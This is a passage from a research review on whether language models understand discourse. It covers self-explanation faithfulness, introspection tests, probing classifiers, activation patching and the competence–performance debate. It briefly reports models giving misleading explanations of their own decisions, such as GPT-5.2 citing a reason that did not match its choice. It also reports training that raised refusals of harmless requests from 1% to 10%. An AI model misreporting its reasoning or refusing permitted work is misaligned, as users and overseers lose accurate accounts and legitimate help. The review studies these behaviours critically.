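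In the first experiment, the researchers started with 1,048 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and kept the 294 on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It was higher for pairs of similar models, so the judgements carried some information about probabilities. But a model predicted itself no better than nearly identical models or other models in its family. After the researchers corrected for similarity, models were slightly worse at predicting themselves than at predicting unrelated models.

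In the second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a passage. They used 1,000 items each of Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two kinds have no right answer, so models couldn't agree merely because both were correct. This should have made any self-knowledge easier to detect, but again a model had no advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same for the largest models alone.

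A null result can't prove that self-knowledge is absent, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. The low correlations also made any advantage from self-knowledge hard to detect. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the common reading of self-explanations as reports of how a model chose. A model that explains its choice by subject-verb agreement may be applying general knowledge of grammar, as a linguist would, without drawing on what made it assign that sentence a higher probability.

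### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt, and found signs of self-knowledge. A model predicted its own replies better than a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the two models might have differed in other ways, since the study had no nearly identical model for comparison. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model has an advantage because it shares its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show it is aware of how it processes anything.

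Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, so the causes of the choices were known. The models then reported those weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model's habits rather than from observing a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge might be good enough for testing explanations. One could train a model to resolve pronouns by gender in some texts and by order of mention in others, then check whether its explanations name the right cue.

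In a test of newer models, explanations did help an observer predict behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Each model made a yes-or-no decision and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. The measure of faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

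gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would take no active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

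The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family of the model being explained. Around nine tenths of an explanation's value for prediction therefore did not require self-knowledge. The remaining tenth may reflect self-knowledge, but the comparison again did not include a very similar model, which might have explained the decision just as well.

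Other apparent successes have failed closer tests. One model seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the model generally reported a high temperature whenever the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, because it was judging the style of the text, as any reader could.

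Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in experiments where models learned to predict labels taken from their own internal activations. A simple classifier that used only the input words did as well or better. They also re-examined a test in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's processing and ask whether it notices. In added trials that suggested the concept through the prompt alone, four open models also often reported tampering with their activations. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models can notice such an intervention even when they cannot identify the concept.

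### Training explanations to match behaviour

Training may help models explain themselves more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on faithful one-word explanations also gave more faithful explanations when they could use several words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to explain itself takes less data than training a different model to explain it.

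*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make its descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. The model describes how it handles some kind of request and, in a separate run, responds to a request of that kind. A scoring program or a prompted model rates how well the description fits the response, and reinforcement learning rewards a good fit. The training can change the description, the behaviour or both. The paper did not test pronouns, but a model that explains its choices by gender and actually makes them by order could learn either to give order as its reason or to start using gender.

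Their simplest experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model first learned to write realistic sequences of heads and tails for every coin, and to state the chance of heads for half of them. The researchers then took most of the other half and rewarded the model for stating chances that fitted its own sequences. They set aside ten coins to test whether the skill carried over. They measured the match between stated chances and sequences with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model does no better than always stating the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the coins used for this training. It reached 0.64 on the ten others, about the same as for a model that had learned the true chances of all the training coins directly.

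In a second experiment, Google's Gemini read Llama's description of what it would refuse and wrote requests that should trigger a refusal. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training that changed only its descriptions. When the researchers changed its behaviour instead, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, a considerable drawback, although the researchers call the increase insubstantial in their abstract.

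Without precautions, the model tended to describe all its behaviour with the principle "be safe", which is consistent with almost any behaviour and so doesn't help predict it. A model explaining its discourse choices could similarly say "I chose the translation that fits the context", which would agree with every choice it makes. Pres and colleagues discouraged such answers by using a structured prompt to ask what the model would and would not write, and under what conditions.

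### Follow-up questions about a discourse relation

The experiments above mostly test explanations on tasks other than discourse. *Discursive Socratic Questioning* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests discourse relations directly, using follow-up questions instead of free explanations. One item pairs "they keep changing their prices" with "It's very frustrating". A model could label the relation as causal by luck, so the test uses three kinds of question.

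| Kind of question | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Are the changing prices the reason for the frustration? | True |
| Counterfactual | Do the changing prices contrast with the frustration? | False |
| Converse | Is the frustration the result of the changing prices? | Same as for the targeted question |

The final score is the product of three proportions: correct answers to targeted questions, correct answers to counterfactual questions, and matching answers to converse questions. A model that answers "True" to everything scores 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

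The researchers wrote 22,380 questions about 11 relations in the Penn Discourse TreeBank. GPT-4 scored 0.41, GPT-3.5 scored 0.21, and Vicuna-13B, an open model based on Llama 2, scored 0.33. The untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.10, which is worse than guessing. Each score is the product of three proportions, so it looks worse than the underlying answers. GPT-4 would get 0.41 if each of its proportions were about 75%.

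GPT-4 scored 0.61 when the second sentence added to the same situation but 0.05 for concession, the relation on which every model also failed in the test with invented words. The paper's table shows that all ten models did better when the effect came second than when the cause did, although its text states the opposite. GPT-4 scored 0.35 with the effect second and 0.12 with the cause second. Adding the missing connective raised Vicuna's overall score from 0.33 to 0.40.

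Two graduate students checked 61 of the event pairs and confirmed about 95% of those selected as showing the relation. They did not check the relations treated as false in the counterfactual questions, some of which might also hold. On the converse questions, the agreement of one model trained on program code rose from 82% to almost 100% when the prompt included its earlier answers, but the model could have copied those answers.

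Miao and colleagues call their method a test of faithfulness, but they use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's understanding is consistent and reliable. A model could pass by using word associations that happen to support all three answers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure behaviour and don't reveal its causes.

### Explaining what a speaker implies

*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares models' choices with their explanations on 200 dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. Each dialogue contains a line that implies something it doesn't state. In one, Wei lets slip that she sneaked out of her home, then claims she meant that she skated out, an excuse she can make because the two verbs share a Chinese character. The model chooses among four readings of her claim. The correct one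 is that she is trying to cover up her mistake, and another takes the skating literally.

GPT-4 chose correctly 94% of the time, and ten native speakers averaged 93% on a sample of 32 questions. CausalLM, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, and GPT-3.5 scored 55%.

In a second experiment, five of the models explained the implied meaning without being given any options. Fifteen native speakers studying linguistics rated the explanations for 32 dialogues. The reasonability rating measured how well an explanation agreed with the interpretation the researchers had written.

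| Model | Correct choices (%) | Reasonability | Logic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 4.24 | 4.65 | 4.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 3.17 | 4.09 | 4.86 |
| CausalLM | 78.5 | 2.33 | 3.48 | 4.13 |

CausalLM chose better than GPT-3.5 but explained much worse. A tester who looked only at its choices would have overestimated how well it could put an implied meaning into words. It may have understood more than its ratings suggest, because it often mixed English words and meaningless strings into its Chinese. In one dialogue, a woman mocks a drunken man by asking whether he can't drink an absurd amount in one go. CausalLM's explanation was largely right, but it switched to English at the end for "forgot his place".

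How the researchers measured choices may also have favoured CausalLM. They compared the probabilities of the letters A to D for the open models, whereas GPT-3.5 had to write out an answer. The explanations concern what a character meant rather than why the model chose a reading, so even GPT-4's high ratings are evidence that it interpreted the character correctly, not that it explained its own choice faithfully.

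## Evidence from inside the model

All the tests so far use a model's answers or output probabilities. With an open model, researchers can also examine the model's internal computations. Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Recording the activations can show whether a model that answers wrongly had the information for the right answer, and changing them during a run can show which ones affect the answer. Outsiders can't do either with closed commercial models, so the experiments below use open models that newer systems have since overtaken.

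### How a probing classifier works

A probing classifier, as described earlier, predicts a label from activations. Suppose the label is whether a second sentence gives the reason for the first, as in "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference." From the activations h at the last token, a simple classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the probability that the second sentence is a reason. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of labelled pairs. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there are two, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82, so the classifier answers "reason".

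A classifier's accuracy means little without a comparison, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One is with a language model with random weights, whose activations still preserve much information about the input. Another, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is with random labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called its selectivity. A classifier that scores 88% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 8 points, which suggests that most of its success came from memorising. Simple linear classifiers like the one above tend to have high selectivity. However, Hewitt and Liang designed their check for properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to whole sentences.

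Even a selective classifier doesn't show that the model uses the information. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. The classifier may also rely on something that only correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that seems to detect a word's grammatical category but may only be recognising the word. In the train example, the classifier could learn that "had to" often appears in reasons, without any information about how the two sentences connect.

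Some researchers have tested whether a model uses the information a classifier finds by altering that information. Belinkov describes two such experiments, with differing results. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a classifier for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on subject–verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property the classifier could predict well did not always do much harm to word prediction.

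### Discourse relations across languages

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) applied the method to seven small models, most with about 110 million parameters. For most of the models, classifiers picked the correct next sentence from four candidates at least 80% of the time. They did badly at ordering three to seven shuffled sentences, with a correlation to the true order of at most about 0.4. GPT-2 was among the weaker models, perhaps partly because the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence. GPT-2's activations for the first words can't reflect the later ones, while those of an encoder such as BERT can.

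*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models represent coherence relations the same way across languages. The researchers used 23 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and about 224,000 annotated relations in 13 languages. The annotations follow four schemes with different labels, which the researchers mapped onto a common set of 17 labels.

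Their classifiers take attention scores as input instead of activations. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a score is the weight one token gives to another. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel. For each head, the researchers kept three scores: the highest within the first passage, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two.

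The best classifier used Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, and identified the right relation 58.2% of the time on average. A conventional system built for the task scored 47.9% when trained on all the datasets together, but 65.7% when a separate version was trained on each. Larger models generally did better, although Aya outperformed models twice its size.

The table shows how well classifiers for Aya carried over from one language to another.

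| Test language | Trained on English only (%) | Trained on the test language only (%) | Trained on all 13 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 45 | 49 | 51 |
| Spanish | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| Turkish | 37 | 47 | 54 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 40 | 61 | 63 |
| Thai | 22 | 87 | 83 |
| Italian | 16 | 47 | 51 |

The English classifier's results in the first column are the best evidence of a shared representation, because a classifier trained on all the languages could learn a separate pattern for each. In French and Spanish, the English classifier came within 5 points of one trained on the language itself, though it had an advantage because English supplies more than half of the data. The English classifier's failure in Thai and Italian doesn't prove that Aya represents relations differently there, because the datasets also differ in genre and in which relations are common. The Thai texts are all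 news, and their annotators marked only relations with an explicit connective.

The evidence about annotation schemes is weaker. One classifier handled all four after the mapping, but the main results measure transfer between languages rather than schemes. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Of 303 comparisons that point out a similarity, the classifier labelled 52 correctly and 141 as contrasts or concessions. Eichin and colleagues note that some of the original datasets don't separate similarity from difference.

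The researchers trained classifiers on one layer at a time. Accuracy rose quickly with depth and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of about 40. In Turkish and Thai, it then fell by almost half in the higher layers before rising again in the last. The researchers conclude that the languages are most alike in the middle of the model.

One weakness of prompts that ask for a relation label, such as Li and Carenini's, is that the model must know what the annotators meant by "elaboration". A classifier avoids this problem, but it learned the annotators' meaning from thousands of examples, so its score reflects its own training as well as the model's knowledge.

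### Stories with one inconsistency

A direct comparison needs internal and behavioural measures of the same texts. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first story and has never worried about her diet in the second. The two stories are otherwise identical, including the later sentence in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for reading experiments, and the team wrote the other seven with help from the chatbot Claude.

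They took four measurements from each of six models:

- The perplexity of the cheeseburger sentence, which is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.
- The accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the activations at the end of that sentence.
- The accuracy of a classifier that uses the activations at the end of the story.
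- The model's own rating of the story's coherence from 1 to 7, averaged over 30 versions of the prompt.

The first four columns of figures give the share of stories that each measurement sorted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Perplexity (%) | Classifier, at the inconsistency (%) | Classifier, at the end (%) | Rating (%) | Average rating, coherent and incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
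| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 67 | 59 | 6.3 and 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 94 | 82 | 77 | 6.5 and 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 80 | 68 | 72 | 6.6 and 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83 | 96 | 82 | 71 | 6.2 and 5.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85 | 85 | 60 | 52 | 6.2 and 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 77 | 84 | 63 | 74 | 6.2 and 5.0 |

Every model had higher perplexity on the incoherent version, in line with the surprisal tests described earlier. The classifiers at the critical sentence also did well. The models' ratings were much less sensitive to incoherence. Four of the six models gave the incoherent stories an average above 5.5, and a true-or-false question about coherence worked no better. Ratings of the stories' quality differed even less between the two versions.

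De Langis and colleagues write that the reasoning models' ratings were not substantially better than those of the ordinary models. That fits R1-Distill-Llama, but Qwen3 rated the incoherent stories 1.2 points lower than the coherent ones, while Qwen2.5 7B rated the two versions almost the same. Qwen3 is also a newer model, so the improvement may not come from reasoning. Its written reasoning also contained false alarms, such as calling it "a bit odd" that a man who goes for walks also does other workouts.

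The classifiers had an easier task than the models. The researchers trained them on labelled stories and specified where to look, whereas a model giving a rating had to find the problem and decide how much it mattered. A person might also give 6 out of 7 to a story with one slip, but the study has no human ratings for comparison. One of the three wordings of the coherence question asked the model to "rate the quality of the story", though the scale ran from poor to high coherence.

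The lower accuracy at the end of the story suggests another explanation. The model may detect the problem at the cheeseburger sentence but not carry that information forward. The information could still be available, though, because attention lets later tokens draw on that sentence's activations.

A wrong rating also does not prove that the model lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a system that always chooses the same answer, even though its score for the other answer reveals which is right. A model could likewise rate every story 6 but give "4" a higher probability after an incoherent story than after a coherent one. Comparing the probabilities of the possible ratings would test this, much as Pasternak's scoring of forced choices did for stress.

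The classifiers may also have detected unexpected events rather than incoherence. A cheeseburger is unexpected after ten years of vegetarianism, but good stories contain many unexpected events. To separate the two, the researchers used a third version of the stories, with a passage that resolves the conflict. In Mary's case, a friend had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary.

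| Versions to tell apart | Classifier accuracy across the six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Coherent and incoherent | 80–92 |
| Explained and incoherent | 41–64 |
| Explained and coherent | 43–54 |

A classifier that detected incoherence should have done well on the second row, but this one barely beat guessing, even at each model's best layer. The researchers suggest that models learn what to expect in a story without building a full picture of its events. But if the cheeseburger is still unexpected in the third row, a classifier that detected unexpectedness should have done well there, and this one did no better. The explanations may have made the order less surprising, or 25 stories of each kind may be too few. The standard is also strict, because an explanation only partly removes the difficulty for human readers.

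### Violations of setting and of character

In 15 of the 25 pairs, someone acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, something conflicts with the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert or faded jeans at a formal restaurant. De Langis and colleagues report that models were more sensitive to violations of setting, perhaps because models can use general knowledge about deserts but can learn only from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

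The perplexity figures support this less clearly than they seem to. For Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity on the original 18 pairs rose from 22.1 to 35.8 (1.62 times) when the setting was violated, and from 6.5 to 11.3 (1.74 times) when a trait was. The setting increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity is an exponential measure, so the ratio is the better comparison, and by ratio the trait violations had the larger effect. The same is true of Qwen2.5 72B, while setting violations still had the larger effect on the other four models.

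Classifiers were also generally more accurate on the setting stories, though there were only 10 pairs. The researchers found no significant difference in how long people took to read the target sentences, at 1,968 milliseconds in the setting stories and 1,914 in the others. But these overall reading times don't show whether one kind of inconsistency slowed people down more than the other, so it is still uncertain whether models differ from people here.

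### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether a piece of information inside a model affects its answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used it on sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where the model fills the gap with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. The test has three steps, shown here with invented scores. The score is the log odds of "able" over "unable", so a positive score means the model prefers "able".

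1. Run the "yet" sentence. The score is −2.
2. Run the "so" sentence and save its activations. The score is 3.
3. Run the "yet" sentence again, but at one layer replace the activations of "yet" with those saved from "so". The score is now 1.

The effect is the share of the distance between the two original scores that the change covers:

effect = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

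Here the base is the "yet" run and the source is the "so" run. An effect of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means the model answered as if it had read "so".

Copying the activations of "so" at the first layer is almost the same as changing the word, so an effect there is unsurprising. The layer where the effect ends is more informative. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, copying at the connective changed the answer only in the early and middle layers. At the last token, copying a layer's full output began to reverse the answer around layer 15. By then, the information from the connective had apparently reached the last token, where the model produces its answer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift from the relevant noun to the last token in sentences about who saw whom.

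Bhattacharyya and Wein also included sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", so a model couldn't succeed by always pairing "so" with "able". But they had only 30 test sentences and covered two relations.

Patching and classifiers can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the objects altered the answer, although a classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a classifier could recover the count from these activations, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

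The same test could help explain the ratings of Mary's story. A researcher could copy the activations at the cheeseburger sentence from the incoherent version into the coherent one and see whether the rating falls. If it doesn't, the model probably rates stories without using the information that the classifier found there. De Langis and colleagues did not try this.

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) applies patching to coreference, looking for the attention heads that find the antecedent when small Qwen3 models and GPT-2 choose between a singular and a plural pronoun.

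### A circuit for discourse relations in GPT-2

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) searched GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, for all the connections that matter for a discourse relation. A connection carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. Together, the connections that matter form a circuit.

The completion task shows the model the start of a text and two possible continuations. The right continuation is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The researchers took the original texts from annotated collections and had GPT-4o-mini write the alternative continuations, which gave 27,754 contrastive pairs. One author checked 40 pairs and found them all valid.

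To measure a connection e, they ran the "but" version and replaced the value of e with its value from the "so" run. If L is the model's score for the original continuation minus its score for the alternative, the importance of the connection is

g(e) = L("but" run with e replaced) − L("but" run).

Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they estimated g(e) from the slope of L, which was about 1,000 times faster. They then replaced the most important connections together and calculated how much of the full model's preference for the original continuation this restored.

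About 200 connections restored roughly 90% of the behaviour, averaged over 13 relations from the Penn Discourse TreeBank. Miao and Kan put the size of such a circuit at about 0.2% of the model's connections. (They call the restored share "faithfulness", a sense unrelated to faithful explanations.) Randomly chosen connections had almost no effect until there were more than 1,000. A known circuit for a different task, completing "Mary gave a beer to" with the name of the other person in the text, restored about half, and for two of the 13 relations it did at least as well as the discourse circuits. Much of the behaviour may therefore depend on general machinery for predicting words.

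The circuits also worked on texts with other annotation schemes. With about 200 connections, they worked nearly as well as circuits the researchers had found using those texts. They transferred least well to informal chat between players of a board game, where 100 connections restored only about 50%.

Circuits for different relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Some of this overlap could reflect a common way of handling relations, but part of each circuit may only handle the choice between two displayed continuations, which every item requires.

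This possibility is serious because GPT-2 medium could not do the task at first. After training on the question format alone, it chose correctly in 46% of the original versions and 58% of the altered ones. Miao and Kan then trained it on separate examples of the completion task, which raised both figures to 80%. That training may have partly produced the circuit, and the circuit can't show how GPT-2 handled discourse relations beforehand. GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer connections, but only after the same kind of training.

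During training, the model could also have learned a shortcut of matching "but" with a continuation that contains a negative word, because the instructions to GPT-4o-mini suggested negation or other signs of contrast for connectives like "but". A small check with 65 continuations written by one of the authors gave similar curves, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Bhattacharyya and Wein's results don't have this weakness because they used Llama and Mistral without training them on the task, but they didn't test whether such a small set of connections could restore the behaviour.

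## Arguments about what test behaviour shows about capability

A test score records what a model did with certain items. To infer discourse knowledge from the score, researchers need a further assumption, and they disagree about which assumptions hold for language models. Linguists and psychologists faced the same problem when studying people, and much of the debate is about whether their solution also works for models.

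### Competence and performance in people

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they do with it on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives examples of performance that falls short of competence. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Most people follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost in "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know the rule for putting one clause inside another, but run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, fails because they don't know the language.

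The distinction has changed what psychologists conclude from failure. Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, they looked longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. But removing an obstacle doesn't always uncover hidden knowledge. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair" and wants researchers to apply the same standard to machines.

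### Two inferences and the premises they need

Suppose a model takes a test of whether it can link pronouns to their antecedents. The argument from a pass is:

1. The model passed.
2. A model without the knowledge would have failed (the no-shortcut premise).
3. So the model has the knowledge.

The argument from a failure is:

1. The model failed.
2. A model with the knowledge would have passed (the no-obstacle premise).
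3. So the model lacks the knowledge.

Both arguments are logically valid, so whether they are sound depends on the middle premise. The no-shortcut premise is false if word associations give away the answer, and the no-obstacle premise is false if the prompt is confusing. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model without instruction tuning that takes a test about a character's mistaken belief. The model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

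Neither premise is ever certain, and Bayes' rule shows how much a result should count:

odds of knowledge after = odds before × P(result | knowledge) / P(result | no knowledge)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without the relevant knowledge guesses on a two-option item and passes half the time, while a model with the knowledge passes 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the knowledge by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the prompt is so confusing that even a model with the knowledge passes only 55% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, which barely changes them. If a shortcut lets a model without the knowledge pass 85% of the time, and a model with it still passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06.

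School exams rely on the no-shortcut premise too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why it usually holds for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant text as valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that

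if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in S wrong. The same is guaranteed for models only if all their misunderstandings are in Fₕ.

To check whether they do, the researchers used definitions as the keystone, since a person who can define a concept has normally understood it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they saw. (The paper gives this last figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.)

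These results count against the no-shortcut premise for definitions. But the study relies on the no-obstacle premise, because it treats misapplying a concept as misunderstanding it. In one example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that don't fit it, and then recognises that they don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues see such cases as signs that the model's concept is incoherent. They could equally be performance errors, since GPT-4o's recognition that the lines don't rhyme suggests that it had the knowledge when it wrote them.

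### "Airplanes Aren't Birds"

If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, researchers could stop drawing conclusions about the models' competence. Callegari and Simonsen (2026) recommend this in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models: Airplanes Aren't Birds*. Their argument has four steps.

1. Linguists designed the traditional tests to reveal human competence.
2. Models don't acquire language as people do and have no competence in the human sense.
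3. Similar output doesn't imply similar processes, just as birds and airplanes both fly but by different means.
4. So these tests can't support the same conclusions about a model's competence as about a person's.

Callegari and Simonsen would keep performance tests, which measure how a model behaves. On their view, GPT-4's 89% on the deixis items shows how often it picks the consistent form of address in such dialogues, but not that it knows what a Russian speaker knows about "you".

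If competence "in the human sense" includes the way people acquire language, no test could show that a model has it, and the question of whether the model can track an antecedent remains unanswered. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this problem by redefining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By these definitions, a model that adds numbers by a general method is competent at addition even if people use a different method, but a model that looks up memorised sums is not. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a general method only because it isn't the human one.

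Millière and Rathkopf nevertheless agree with part of the airplane argument. They see no reason to take for granted that the background assumptions psychologists rely on when drawing inferences about people also hold for models. The argument is therefore a good reason not to borrow the no-shortcut premise from research on people. Testers may still be able to establish the premise for models directly, with controls such as removing the context or swapping it for one that reverses the answer.

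### Can a model fail despite having the knowledge?

The linguist Roni Katzir rejected the idea in 2023. Hu and Levy quote his view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". They take him to mean that more time can't help a model, because it always runs the same computation on the same text, whereas a person who has trouble with a sentence can reread it. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they do better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they can write more before answering.

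Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle for models.

- Task demands. In one study, people outperformed models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
- Limits on computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In a WinoGrande sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks and mason jars needs larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", the right answer.
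- Interference. Small models trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still make mistakes, because memorised answers compete with it until further training removes them.

The changed answer on the glow-stick sentence is weak evidence by itself, because the sentence is a single item with two options. But the model's scores on whole benchmarks also rose with more repetitions.

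Any failure could be blamed on obstacles like these. Millière and Rathkopf therefore count a cause as an obstacle only if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes, and they recommend looking inside the model to check. A tester who can't do that can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score rises, as researchers did for infants and for Nim. But this change may also supply the missing knowledge. For example, examples in a prompt can teach a model the answer pattern as well as show it what the task is.

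Researchers should make the same allowances for errors by models and by people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in which models need near-perfect scores to count as competent, while researchers dismiss human mistakes as slips. To be consistent, researchers could either discount some errors for both groups or count them for both under matched conditions. Models may even have an advantage over people. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* uses sentences nested inside one another to explore whether a model without human memory limits would come closer than people do to the competence that linguists describe.

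### What makes a test valid

In social science, a construct is what a test is supposed to measure, and a test is valid if it measures its construct properly. Porada's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, applies this framework to coreference.

The thesis explains measurement with two thermometers. The true temperature τ is the construct, and the readings x₁ and x₂ depend on it:

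x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁

x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂

Each w is a weight, and the errors ε are independent of each other. If both instruments measure temperature, their readings should rise and fall together, which is convergent validity. They shouldn't follow something else, such as humidity, which is discriminant validity. Agreement alone doesn't show that the readings are right, because two thermometers hanging in the sun will agree and both be wrong. Similarly, two pronoun tests could agree because both can be answered using the same word associations.

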